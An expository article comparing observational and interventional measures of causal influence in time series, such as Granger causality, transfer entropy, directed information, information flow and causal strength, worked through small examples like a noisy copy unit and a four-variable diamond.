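# Observational and interventional measures of causal influence in time series from recurrent networks and robots

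## What the measures are computed from: recordings, interventions and transition matrices

Measures of causal influence quantify how strongly one part of a system affects another over time. Researchers apply them to brain regions, interacting software agents, recurrent neural networks (artificial networks whose units feed their output back into the network, so each state depends on earlier ones), and the sensors and motors of robots. The data are usually time series of a few variables, each with a value at every time step.

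Measures of causal influence differ in what they take "affects" to mean. One family equates influence with prediction. Its best-known member, transfer entropy, is the information a source's past gives about a target's next state beyond what the target's own past gives. A second family, which includes information flow, equates influence with response, meaning what the target does when someone sets the source to a chosen value. The third family starts from a complete table of how the system moves on from each of its states. Effective information, for instance, is the mutual information between present and next state when an analyst sets the present state uniformly at random. All three definitions are reasonable, but they can disagree about the same system, so we need to know when and why they disagree and what conclusions each can support.

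Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, complained that researchers measured prediction and then drew conclusions about causes, sometimes equating the two. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that people still routinely describe transfer entropy as a measure of "causality", although a common driver of two variables can produce transfer entropy between them.

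### Entropy and shared information

Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

In *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025), entropy measures only what an observer did not already know. One toss of a fair coin therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, n tosses have n bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits per toss.

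Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that an observer still has, on average, after learning Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

If X is the first of two fair coin tosses and Y is the total number of heads, then half the time Y is 0 or 2, which determines X. The other half, Y is 1 and X is equally likely to be heads or tails. So H(X|Y) is half a bit.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that Y brought about:

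I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the coin and the count, the mutual information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so swapping X and Y gives the same value, even though the coin helps to determine the count and not the reverse.

Conditional mutual information is the same drop for an observer who already knows a third variable, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Conditioning on Z can decrease or increase the mutual information between X and Y. Suppose X and Y are two people's records of the same fair coin toss, Z. The records share 1 bit, but once Z is known, neither adds anything about the other, so the conditional value is 0. Now suppose X and Z are separate fair coin tosses and Y records whether they match. Y alone gives no information about X, but Y and Z together determine it, so conditioning on Z raises the value from 0 to 1 bit. *A framework for the local information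 dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) gives the general rule that conditioning on Z removes the information about X that Y and Z both carry, and adds synergy, the information about X that they give only when taken together.

In principle, an analyst can compute any of these quantities from a trajectory, a recorded sequence of states that nobody interfered with. The analyst counts how often each combination of values occurs, converts the counts to probabilities and puts them into the formula, without using any information about causes.

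### Seeing a value and setting it

In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), this means that intervening to change X would change Y when all the other variables in the graph are held at some suitable values. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes, and adding an intermediate variable can turn a direct cause into an indirect one.

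Standard causal graphs contain no loops, so feedback in recurrent networks and robots is usually represented by giving each unit a separate node at every time step. If two units drive each other, arrows run from each unit's node to the other's node at a later time step.

A graph shows only which variables depend on which. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) also gives each node a mechanism, which is a table with the probability of each of the node's values, given the values of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete set of values. The paper's measure of information flow uses this formalism.

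p(all values) = Π p(value of node | values of its direct causes)

Intervening on X means setting it to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. The operation, written do(x), replaces X's mechanism in the product with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. This removes the arrows into X in the graph. A randomised drug trial does this in practice, since a coin flip, rather than education or insurance, decides who takes the drug.

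p(y|x) is the probability of y among the occasions when X happened to be x. p(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where these probabilities differ, although bananas have no effect on migraines. A woman is short of potassium on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and, independently, gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days each has probability 0.1.

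The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on days when she doesn't. Eating a banana is evidence of potassium deficiency, since 69% of banana days are days of deficiency. But if someone else decides whether she eats one, potassium no longer influences the choice, and the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way. So p(migraine|banana) is 0.65 and p(migraine|do(banana)) is 0.26. Potassium is a common driver, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated.

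Recordings alone can sometimes yield the interventional number. If the record includes potassium, an analyst can compute the migraine rate on banana days separately for days with and without the deficiency, then weight each rate by how common days of that kind are overall, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. This is the simplest case of Pearl's back-door adjustment. It works only if the record includes the right variable and every combination of banana and deficiency sometimes occurs.

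### A noisy copy unit and its transition matrix

A system of two binary units, X and Y, is enough to compare the measures. At each time step, X is a random bit that doesn't depend on anything earlier. With probability 0.9, Y takes the value X had one step before, and otherwise it takes the opposite value. The only arrows in the causal graph go from X at one step to Y at the next.

The noisy copy unit comes in two versions with the same mechanism for Y. X is 1 half the time in the fair version and nine times in ten in the biased version.

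Because no arrow points into X, Y is 1 with probability 0.9 after X = 1, whether we observe X at 1 or set it to 1. Observing Y and setting Y have different implications for X. In the fair version, observing Y at 1 raises the probability that X was 1 a step earlier from 0.5 to 0.9, while setting Y to 1 leaves that probability at 0.5.

A transition matrix is a table that gives, for every possible state of a system, the probability of each next state. Two binary units have four joint states, so the matrix has four rows and four columns. Each row is a present state, with X's value written first, and sums to 1. For the fair version it is:

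| Present (X,Y) | Next 0,0 | Next 0,1 | Next 1,0 | Next 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0,1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1,0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1,1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

And for the biased version:

| Present (X,Y) | Next 0,0 | Next 0,1 | Next 1,0 | Next 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0,1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
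| 1,0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1,1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Each entry is the product of the two units' probabilities. In the biased version, the transition from 0,0 to 1,0 has probability 0.81, because X becomes 1 with probability 0.9 and Y correctly copies X's old value of 0 with probability 0.9. Multiplying is valid only if the units update independently given the present state, which *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017), a software package for integrated information, requires of any system it analyses. The rows come in identical pairs because Y's present value doesn't affect the next state.

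A transition matrix gives the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, but it doesn't specify how much weight each state should get in an average. An analyst can weight the states by how often the system visits them when left to run, or weight them all equally. Mayner and colleagues weight them equally because they aim to capture direct causal relations across a single step, without the influence of the earlier history that made some states common. The choice makes no difference in the fair version, which spends a quarter of its time in each of the four states when left to run. It changes the average a good deal in the biased version, which spends about 74% of its time in 1,1 and under 2% in 0,0.

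### Watching, setting, and knowing every transition

The measures an analyst can compute depend on what they can do to the system. With only a recorded trajectory, they can get p(y|x) only for the values of x that occurred. For a living brain or someone else's robot, this may be all that is available. *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025) stresses that observational methods depend completely on selecting the right variables. The banana case shows why, since if potassium is not recorded, more data will not bring 0.65 down to 0.26.

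An experimenter who can set some of the variables can measure p(y|do(x)) for them, even at values the system never takes by itself. Ay and Polani emphasize this because their interventional probabilities follow from the mechanisms, so they are defined even for states that are never observed. Their approach therefore counts dependences that never appear in ordinary operation. Setting a unit in a simulated network means overwriting a number, but setting a variable in a physical system can be expensive, or impossible for the variable that matters.

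The most demanding kind of access is knowledge of the probability of each next state from every current state. Mayner and colleagues describe measuring these probabilities directly by putting the system into each possible state, recording what follows, and repeating this many times if the system is noisy. Someone who built the system can derive the probabilities from its rules instead. Neither method extends easily to continuous variables, which have infinitely many possible states. Partly for this reason, *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) replaces perturbation with a joint probability distribution, which an analyst can estimate by fitting a model to data.

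### When a recorded matrix is causal

A matrix estimated by counting transitions in a trajectory has the same form as the tables above, but Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, warn that matrices inferred from observation "generally do not encode causal effects". Such a matrix does encode them if the recorded state is the complete state, with no hidden common causes, and the next state depends only on the present one. Any association between the present state and the next must then come from the causal arrow between them, so p(next|present) equals p(next|do(present)).

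The noisy copy unit shows how each assumption can fail. Suppose an unrecorded unit Z emits fair random bits, which X repeats one step later and Y repeats two steps later with probability 0.9. Counting transitions of X and Y gives exactly the same matrix as the fair version, but setting X has no effect on Y. The matrix can also miss a real influence. If X is fair and Y copies it after two steps instead of one, every row of the one-step matrix is the same, so the matrix shows no influence of X on Y.

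Counting also requires the system to visit all its states. In 100 steps of the biased version, state 0,0 occurs about twice, which is too few visits to estimate four probabilities well. If X were stuck at 1, the rows for X = 0 would be blank, and we could not tell from the recording whether Y copies X or ignores it. Lizier and Prokopenko had this problem with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update by a fixed rule from their own state and their neighbours'. When they allowed for two possible causes on each side of a cell instead of one, the automaton never produced all the combinations they needed, and they had to rely on their knowledge of the rule. They also use an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which a short circuit starts a fire if something flammable is nearby, but an overturned stove can start one too. If the record contains no short circuit with something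 flammable nearby and the stove upright, transfer entropy computed from it cannot detect the link between short circuits and fires.

Despite these failures, Pearl showed that recordings can support causal conclusions under strict conditions. The result assumes that the variables are ordered in time, that none are hidden, and that every combination of their values has a nonzero probability. It also assumes that, given a variable's direct causes, the other earlier variables are irrelevant to it, and that the causal graph has no superfluous arrows. The probabilities then determine the graph, which can be found by treating all earlier variables as candidate causes of each variable and removing those that make no difference to its prediction. However, a recording alone cannot establish that no variables are hidden.

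The definitions can disagree even when all their assumptions hold. In the fair version of the noisy copy unit, guesses of Y's next value made without looking at X are right half the time, and looking at X raises that to 90%. In the biased version, Y is 1 on 82% of steps, so always guessing 1 is right that often and looking at X adds only 8 points. Switching X by hand from 0 to 1 raises the probability that Y is 1 from 0.1 to 0.9 in both versions. Whether X has less influence on Y in the biased version therefore depends on whether a measure reflects the improvement in prediction or the effect of switching X. It also depends on how the measure weights X's values. An interventional measure that averages over how often X normally takes each value is also affected by the bias, but one that weights 0 and 1 equally is not.

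## Influence as added prediction: transfer entropy and its relatives

The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed in 1956 that X influences Y to the extent that X's past helps to predict Y. The economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a definition that people could apply to data, which he published in 1969. In their memoir of him, *Clive Granger*, Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013) trace the definition to a paper by Wiener and to Granger's own work on the cross-spectrum, a way of relating two time series frequency by frequency. The definition relies on causes coming before their effects, so only X's past can count.

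Under Granger's full definition, as Schamberg and Coleman (2019) paraphrase it in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy*, X causes Y if all past information in the universe predicts Y better than the same information without X. The definition includes all information to account for common drivers. In the banana example, this information includes the woman's potassium level, and for a forecaster who knows it, the banana adds nothing to the forecast of a migraine.

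Nobody can compute this, so Granger proposed a practical test of whether a model's forecasts get worse when a variable is dropped. Hendry and Teräsvirta point out that the model never contains every relevant variable, so adding another one can reverse the conclusion. They also report that Granger meant the test for forecasts of new data, and was disappointed that people mostly applied it to the data they had fitted their models to.

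### Granger causality: two regressions

In its usual form, Granger causality compares two linear models of the target series. One predicts Y from Y's own recent values, and the other adds recent values of X:

Y_t = a₁Y_{t−1} + … + a_pY_{t−p} + e_t

Y_t = a′₁Y_{t−1} + … + a′_pY_{t−p} + b₁X_{t−1} + … + b_qX_{t−q} + e′_t

Here e and e′ are the prediction errors. The standard measure, which Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, set out in a more general form, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their variances:

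F(X→Y) = ln [var(e) / var(e′)]

If X's past does not improve the prediction, the b coefficients are zero, the two error variances are equal and F is 0. If adding X's past halves the error variance, F is ln 2, or about 0.69.

In their review *Granger Causality*, Shojaie and Fox (2021) write that the linear version assumes, among other things, that effects are linear, the number of relevant past steps is known, statistics stay constant over time, measurements have no error, the sampling rate matches the true delay, and every relevant variable is recorded. They think each of these assumptions is unlikely to hold in practice.

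### Transfer entropy: two uncertainties

In 2000 the physicist Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed a measure that requires no linear model. Many researchers were then estimating coupling by the mutual information between one series and a delayed copy of another. Schreiber objected that this mixes information that passes between two systems with information they share because of a common history or a common input. The alternative begins from a null assumption: if X does not influence Y, then Y's next state has the same probabilities whether or not we take X into account. Transfer entropy is the average error of that assumption, in bits:

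T(X→Y) = H(Y_{t+1} | last k states of Y) − H(Y_{t+1} | last k states of Y, last l states of X)

The entropy before the minus sign is the uncertainty about Y's next state given only Y's recent past, and the entropy after it is the uncertainty given X's recent past as well. Their difference is a conditional mutual information, so it can't be negative. This also means the measure isn't itself an entropy, as the notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) points out.

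Subtracting what Y's own past already predicts changes the result whenever Y has a memory. If two units alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 in step, the present value of either one determines the next value of the other, so the delayed mutual information is 1 bit in both directions. But each unit's present value also determines its own next value, so the other unit adds no information and the transfer entropy is zero in both directions.

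Schreiber simulated 100 identical units in a row, each receiving input from the neighbour on one side only. At a coupling strength of about 0.18, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The units then neither produced nor exchanged information, and the transfer entropy was zero, but the delayed mutual information was 1 bit. Transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was consistent with zero at every coupling strength tried, whereas mutual information was often positive in both directions.

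In another simulated row of units, with each unit's state reduced to 0 or 1, the delayed mutual information was zero and only transfer entropy revealed the coupling. The source made the target slightly more likely to be 0 next when their states matched, and 1 when they differed, so the source's state helped predict the target's next state only when combined with the target's current state. Transfer entropy includes this synergistic information, but *Information Flows?* (2015) objects to treating such information as a flow from the source.

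Transfer entropy also depends on the history length k. Suppose Y repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 and X follows the same pattern one step ahead. With k = 1, Y's present value leaves its next value equally likely to be 0 or 1, but X's present value always equals Y's next value, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. With k = 2, Y's own past is enough to predict its next value, and the transfer entropy is zero. Lizier and Prokopenko say that k should in principle go to infinity, so that information already in the target's past isn't counted as transfer, but in practice k has to be finite.

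### Values for the noisy copy unit

In the noisy copy unit, X consists of independent random bits, so Y's past doesn't help predict Y's next value, and the uncertainty given Y's past is the entropy of Y. This is 1 bit with a fair source. With the biased source, Y is 1 on 82% of steps and the entropy is 0.680 bits. Knowing X's present value leaves only the uncertainty from the one-in-ten copying error, which is 0.469 bits regardless of the source's bias.

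| Quantity | Fair source | Biased source |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about next Y, given Y's past (bits) | 1.000 | 0.680 |
| The same, given X's present value too (bits) | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Transfer entropy from X to Y (bits) | 0.531 | 0.211 |
| Transfer entropy from Y to X (bits) | 0 | 0 |
| Granger causality F from X to Y | 1.02 | 0.49 |

The values are zero because nothing predicts X, so knowing Y's past does not reduce uncertainty about X's next value.

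The difference between 0.531 and 0.211 is entirely due to the source, which carries little information when it is nearly always 1. If X were always 1, the transfer entropy would be zero, even though Y would still respond to a change in X.

The Granger values come from the error variances. With the fair source, Y has a variance of 0.25, and knowing X reduces the error variance to 0.09, so F is ln(0.25/0.09), or 1.02. With the biased source, F is ln(0.1476/0.09), or 0.49. Both measures rank the two versions the same way, but the ratio between them is not constant.

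### The equivalence for Gaussian variables

For Gaussian variables they are. According to *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012), Milan Paluš had already remarked in 2001 that a measure of this kind could be read as an information-theoretic version of Granger's concept. Barnett and colleagues supplied the exact relation. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance σ²:

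H = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the uncertainty that remains about Y given a set of predictors has the same form, with the regression's error variance in place of σ². Subtracting one uncertainty from the other cancels the constants:

T(X→Y) = ½ ln [var(e) / var(e′)] = ½ F(X→Y)

This T is in nats. Using a base-2 logarithm gives bits, so a predictor that halves the error variance transfers half a bit.

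The formula also shows that correlation can lower both measures. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives this effect in general terms. Suppose Y's next value is X's present value plus independent Gaussian noise, where X and the noise each have variance 1. If successive values of X are independent, the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits. If they have a correlation of 0.9 and the mechanism linking X to Y is unchanged, Y's present value partly predicts X's, and the transfer entropy falls to 0.34 bits. It falls further, to 0.26 bits, when conditioned on all of Y's past instead of only its present value.

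Outside the Gaussian case, transfer entropy can be positive where linear Granger causality is zero. If Y's next value is the square of X plus noise, and X is symmetric around zero, the best-fitting straight line is flat, so linear regression misses the influence. Barnett and colleagues note that nonzero Granger causality does, however, imply nonzero transfer entropy. People often choose transfer entropy because it is sensitive to nonlinear effects, but this is no advantage for a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process, which has none. The linear method also has a well-understood significance test, which transfer entropy lacked when Barnett and colleagues wrote.

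Transfer entropy can be infinite when the variables are continuous and there is no noise. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove that this happens from X to Y when X and Y together determine Y's next value exactly, but Y alone leaves a continuous range of values open. Learning X then fixes all of the infinitely many digits of Y's next value. In one of their examples, Y's next value is the fractional part of X + Y, and in another it is the fractional part of 100 times that sum. Someone who knows X and Y to two decimal places can predict the result fairly well in the first case but not at all in the second, yet the transfer entropy is infinite in both. Bian and Bollt recommend rounding the variables to a grid, which gives finite values that can be compared. The size of a transfer entropy in a noiseless continuous system therefore depends on the grid, and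 only whether it is zero or nonzero is a property of the system itself.

### Directed information

Engineers reached a similar quantity from the study of communication. Hans Marko wanted a theory of two-way exchange, in which each party's messages depend on the other's, and tried it out on the social behaviour of two monkeys. In 1990 the information theorist James Massey modified Marko's measure into what is now the standard definition of directed information. For sequences of n steps, it is

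I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁…X_i ; Y_i | Y₁…Y_{i−1}), summed over i from 1 to n

Each term in the sum is the information that X up to step i gives about Y at step i, given Y's earlier values. The sum grows with the length of the record. For 100 steps of the fair noisy copy unit, it is 99 × 0.531, or about 52.6 bits. The first step contributes nothing because Y's first value depends on a value of X from before the record began. With the biased source, the sum is about 20.9 bits. Dividing by the number of steps gives a rate, which approaches the transfer entropy as the record gets longer.

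Directed information also differs from transfer entropy by counting X's value at the same step as Y's. If Y copied X within a single step, transfer entropy would not detect the copying, while the directed information from X to Y would be 0.531 bits per step. But the directed information from Y to X would also be 0.531 bits per step, because information shared within a step has no direction. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) describes transfer entropy as an approximation with limited memory, easier to estimate but less precise about long-range dependence.

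Massey also proved a conservation law, under which the mutual information between two whole sequences equals the directed information from X to Y plus the directed information from Y's past to X. For the noisy copy unit, the second term is zero, so all of the mutual information is directed from X to Y.

### Chains and conditional transfer entropy

With three or more variables, the transfer entropy between two of them can be positive although no arrow connects them. Suppose a random fair bit X drives Z, and Z drives Y, with each copying its driver's previous value with probability 0.9. Y then matches the value X had two steps earlier with probability 0.82, either because both copies were right or because both were wrong. If the calculation includes two past values of X, the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits. (If it includes only X's latest value the result is zero, because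 that value hasn't had time to reach Y.)

Conditional transfer entropy adds Z's past to what both observers know:

T(X→Y | Z) = H(Y_{t+1} | pasts of Y and Z) − H(Y_{t+1} | pasts of Y, Z and X)

For the chain it is zero, because Z's latest value already contains all the information that X's past has about Y's next value. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) calls transfer entropy "complete" when it conditions on all the target's other sources and "apparent" when it conditions on none. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) uses the name causation entropy, and says that ordinary transfer entropy fails to separate direct from indirect coupling because it involves only two processes.

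X still affects Y through Z even though the conditional transfer entropy is zero, so switching X by hand would change Y two steps later. Conditional transfer entropy measures only whether X improves the prediction of Y beyond what the other recorded variables provide, which makes it the right measure for inferring the arrows of a network. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) calculated unconditioned transfer entropy and causation entropy, a conditional version, for Gaussian processes on networks of known shape. On tree-shaped networks, using unconditioned transfer entropy produced many false links, while causation entropy was positive only where a link existed.

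How much each source appears to contribute depends on the order in which the analyst considers them. In the chain, if Z comes first, it supplies 0.531 bits about Y and X adds nothing. If X comes first, it supplies 0.320 bits and Z adds 0.211. The total is 0.531 bits either way, and the remaining 0.469 bits of Y's entropy come from copying noise.

Conditioning handles a common driver in the same way, provided the driver was recorded. Shojaie and Fox simulated a series that drives two others, one after a delay of one step and the other after two. The two driven series had no effect on each other, but when they left out the driver, a Granger test indicated that the series that responded first caused the other. Swapping the delays reversed the apparent direction of influence.

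### What the predictive measures are good for

The practical argument for these measures is that they don't require intervening in the system. Economists, for example, can't rerun a recession with a different interest rate. Shojaie and Fox accept that Granger causality is not generally informative about causal effects, but they argue that knowing which series predict which is useful in itself when experiments are impossible and nobody has a mechanistic model.

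A recording also shows the system under its natural working conditions. Setting a unit by hand may push the network into states it never reaches on its own, so the measured response may play no part in its normal behaviour. Transfer entropy weights each state by how often it occurs. On this view, the drop from 0.531 to 0.211 bits correctly reflects that a biased source contributes less to Y's moment-to-moment variation than a fair one does.

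The number also has an exact meaning that doesn't depend on causation. Tsur and colleagues describe a gambling result in which directed information equals the increase in the growth rate of a bettor's wealth from seeing side information before each bet. In the fair noisy copy unit, someone betting on Y at even odds has no strategy that makes their money grow unless they see X. If they do, the best strategy is to put 90% of the money on the value X indicates and 10% on the other, which multiplies the stake by 1.8 nine times in ten and by 0.2 otherwise. The average of log₂ of those factors is 0.531, so over many bets the money grows by about 44% per bet. With the biased source, seeing X adds only 0.211 bits of growth per bet. The bettor's profit would be the same if X had no effect on Y and both were responding to a hidden driver. I think this is the strongest defence of the predictive view,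 because it shows that transfer entropy measures the right thing for forecasting, compression or betting, where hidden causes don't matter.

### Who claims causation

Proponents disagree about whether the measures can do more than this. Granger held that, under suitable assumptions, some mechanism must connect X to Y if X predicts Y. Shojaie and Fox list the economists Christopher Sims, Ben Bernanke and Alan Blinder among those who have argued that the method can identify causal effects. Tsur and colleagues call directed information "an effective way to detect causality between two sequences".

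Others do not interpret these measures causally. Schamberg and Coleman think Granger causality, without a formal treatment of interventions, is better viewed as a measure of "predictive utility". Lizier and Prokopenko compare transfer entropy with an interventional measure and regard transfer entropy as a measure of observed correlation, not direct effect. A 1982 commentary, recounted by Shojaie and Fox, illustrates the need for caution by using a Granger test to conclude that the gross national product of the United States causes sunspots.

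Some authors describe these measures in causal terms while acknowledging that they may not identify causes. Schreiber wrote that transfer entropy in the simulated row of units reflected "the causality in the system", which was accurate because the coupling was known to run one way. In the same paper, he applied the measure to recordings from a sleeping patient with sleep apnea and found a stronger flow from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, but conceded that both could be responding to a common external trigger. Barnett and colleagues state that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously, yet they present their equivalence result as a framework for "data-driven causal inference". In a summary for general readers, they say the work will help scientists expose causal interactions.

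Much of the disagreement depends on whether the recording is complete. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* finds none of these quantities compelling as a definition of causality because they seem to ignore confounding, but it acknowledges that Maxim Raginsky's work connecting directed information to causal graphs casts doubt on that opinion. Tsur and colleagues set out the connection for two processes with no hidden drivers. Under that condition, observing X's whole sequence and intervening to set it give different predictions of Y only if Y feeds back into X, because X's later values are then evidence about Y's earlier ones. The average gap between the two predictions equals the directed information from Y's past to X. This gap is zero for the noisy copy unit because nothing feeds back into X. But the proof assumes there are no hidden drivers, which was in doubt in the sleeping patient's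 case.

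## Influence as response to intervention: information flow and causal strength

A doctor could settle the question about the sleeping patient by changing the heart rate and watching the breathing. If a pacemaker set the heart rate at random, no outside trigger could be driving both heart rate and breathing, so any remaining relationship would have to come from the heart's effect on breathing. Under the interventional definition, X influences Y only if setting X to different values changes the probabilities of Y's values.

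Anyone who wants to change a system rather than forecast it needs to know about this kind of influence. Eating bananas helps predict the woman's migraines, but giving them up won't prevent any, so an interventional measure of influence from bananas to migraines should be zero.

### A tracer in a river

Ay and Polani compare their measure to the way hydrologists track water. Hydrologists put a dye or a radioactive substance into a river and see where it turns up downstream, which works because the river doesn't normally contain the tracer. To track information, an experimenter injects random noise at one point in the system and measures how much information the other variables then share with it. Because the noise is unrelated to anything already in the system, any information they share with it must have come from the injection.

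The comparison fails for amounts. A little dye shows how much water moves along each branch of the undisturbed river because flows of water add up. Information doesn't add up this way, because two copies of the same bit give a receiver no more information than one, and synergistic sources give more together than the sum of what each gives alone. Injected noise therefore shows where information can travel, but the amount that arrives may differ from the amount that flowed before. Ay and Polani instead calculate the flow from the causal graph and its mechanisms, with the source taking each value as often as it usually does.

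### From mechanisms to bits

Setting a group of variables C removes their mechanisms from the product that gives the probability of all the values:

p(all other values | do(C)) = Π p(value of node | values of its direct causes), over the nodes not in C

This is the truncated factorisation. The values the experimenter chose still appear in the remaining factors as direct causes of other nodes, which is how the intervention affects the rest of the system. Summing over every variable except the target B gives the probability of each value of B.

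B is causally independent of A, with S held fixed, if p(b|do(a),do(s)) is the same for every value a that A is set to. Unlike ordinary independence, this relation isn't symmetric. Ay and Polani prove that it holds for every choice of mechanisms exactly when all directed paths from A to B (those that follow the arrows forwards) go through S. A common driver does not create a directed path between its two effects.

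Information flow measures how far a system departs from causal independence:

Flow(A→B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(a|do(s)) p(b|do(a),do(s)) log₂ [p(b|do(a),do(s)) / p̄(b|do(s))]

p̄(b|do(s)) = Σ p(a′|do(s)) p(b|do(a′),do(s))

The first sum runs over all values of S, A and B, and the second over the values of A. The fraction compares the probability of b when A is set to a with the average of that probability over all of A's values. The average weights each value of A by how often A would take it with S fixed, and each value of S by how often it normally occurs. Replacing every do() with ordinary conditioning turns the formula into conditional mutual information. If S is empty, the flow measures A's effect on B by all routes.

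In the noisy copy unit, S can be empty. With the fair source, Y is 1 with probability 0.5 on average, and setting X to 1 raises this to 0.9. That contributes 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits. Setting X to 0 contributes the same amount, so the flow is 0.531 bits. With the biased source, the average probability that Y is 1 is 0.82. Setting X to 1 raises it to 0.9 and contributes 0.036 bits, while setting X to 0 lowers it to 0.1 and contributes 1.786 bits. X is 1 nine times in ten, so the flow, which is the weighted average, is 0.211 bits.

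The transfer entropy has these same values. Nothing drives X, so observing X and setting it have the same implications for Y. Y's past doesn't help predict Y, so it makes no difference that transfer entropy conditions on that past. Finally, both measures weight X's values by their natural frequencies. That weighting is a choice, and weighting 0 and 1 equally would give 0.531 bits in both versions.

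With the natural weighting, both information flow and transfer entropy would be zero if X were always 1. Ay and Polani describe the flow as the "visible" contribution of a causal effect. A positive flow proves that some directed path leads from A to B without passing through S, but a zero flow proves causal independence only if every value of the source and of the fixed variables has a nonzero probability.

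### The diamond

Ay and Polani's best-known example has four binary variables arranged in a diamond. W is a fair random bit, X and Y each copy W, and Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Since X and Y always match, Z is always 0.

| Pair | Observed: information shared (bits) | Intervened: information flow (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | X→Y: 0 |
| X and Y, with W known or fixed | 0 | X→Y: 0 |
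| W and Z, with Y known or fixed | 0 | W→Z: 1 |

X and Y share 1 bit because both copy W, but setting X does nothing to Y, so the flow between them is zero. In the recording, W and Z share no information because Z never changes. But if someone holds Y at 0, Z becomes a copy of X and therefore of W. If they hold Y at 1, Z becomes the opposite of W. Either way, W determines Z completely, so the flow from W to Z is 1 bit.

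With nothing held fixed, the flow from W to Z is zero, since changing W changes X and Y together and they still match. Holding a variable fixed has therefore raised the flow from 0 to 1 bit, but it can also lower the flow. Suppose a source consists of two independent fair bits, one of which goes directly to the receiver while the other goes through an intermediate variable. The total flow is 2 bits, and holding the intermediate variable fixed reduces it to 1 bit.

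### Cutting an arrow

X is a direct cause of Z in the diamond, but the flow from X to Z can be 0 or 1 bit depending on what is held fixed:

| Held fixed | Flow from X to Z (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Y | 1 |
| W | 0 |
| W and Y | 0 |

When nothing is fixed, Y still copies a random W, so Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of X. Fixing Y reveals X's influence on Z. Fixing W hides it again, because X copies W and can then take only one value.

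*Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) raises essentially this objection. In a version of its example, W is a fair bit, X copies W with a small error rate, and Z is the exclusive-or of X and W. The information flow from X to Z is zero when W is not fixed. When W is fixed, the flow is 0.469 bits at a 10% error rate and 0.081 bits at 1%, and it approaches zero as the error rate does. If X drove W instead, with the same joint probabilities, the flow with W fixed would be 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues think the strength of X's influence on Z shouldn't depend on how X and W came to be correlated.

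They propose five postulates for the strength of an arrow or a set of arrows:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows must still be compatible with the observed probabilities.
- If the whole graph is a single arrow from X to Y, its strength is the mutual information between them.
- The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on Y's mechanism and the joint probabilities of Y's direct causes.
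- The strength of an arrow from X to Y is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y, given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

Causal strength treats each arrow in a causal graph as a wire. The intervention cuts the wire from X to Y and instead feeds Y random values drawn from X's marginal distribution, independently of everything else. X itself is unaffected and continues to drive its other targets, whereas do(x) overrides X for all its targets at once.

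Causal strength is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution and the distribution after the cut. This is the average, over what happens in the intact system, of the logarithm of how much more probable each outcome was before the cut:

C(X→Y) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [p(y|x,z) / Σ p(x′) p(y|x′,z)]

Here z stands for the values of Y's other direct causes, and the sum in the denominator runs over the values x′ that the attacker feeds in. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the cut with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving the same number of doses to people at random, regardless of age or wishes. Causal strength measures how much this would change the probability of infection for people of a given age and intention.

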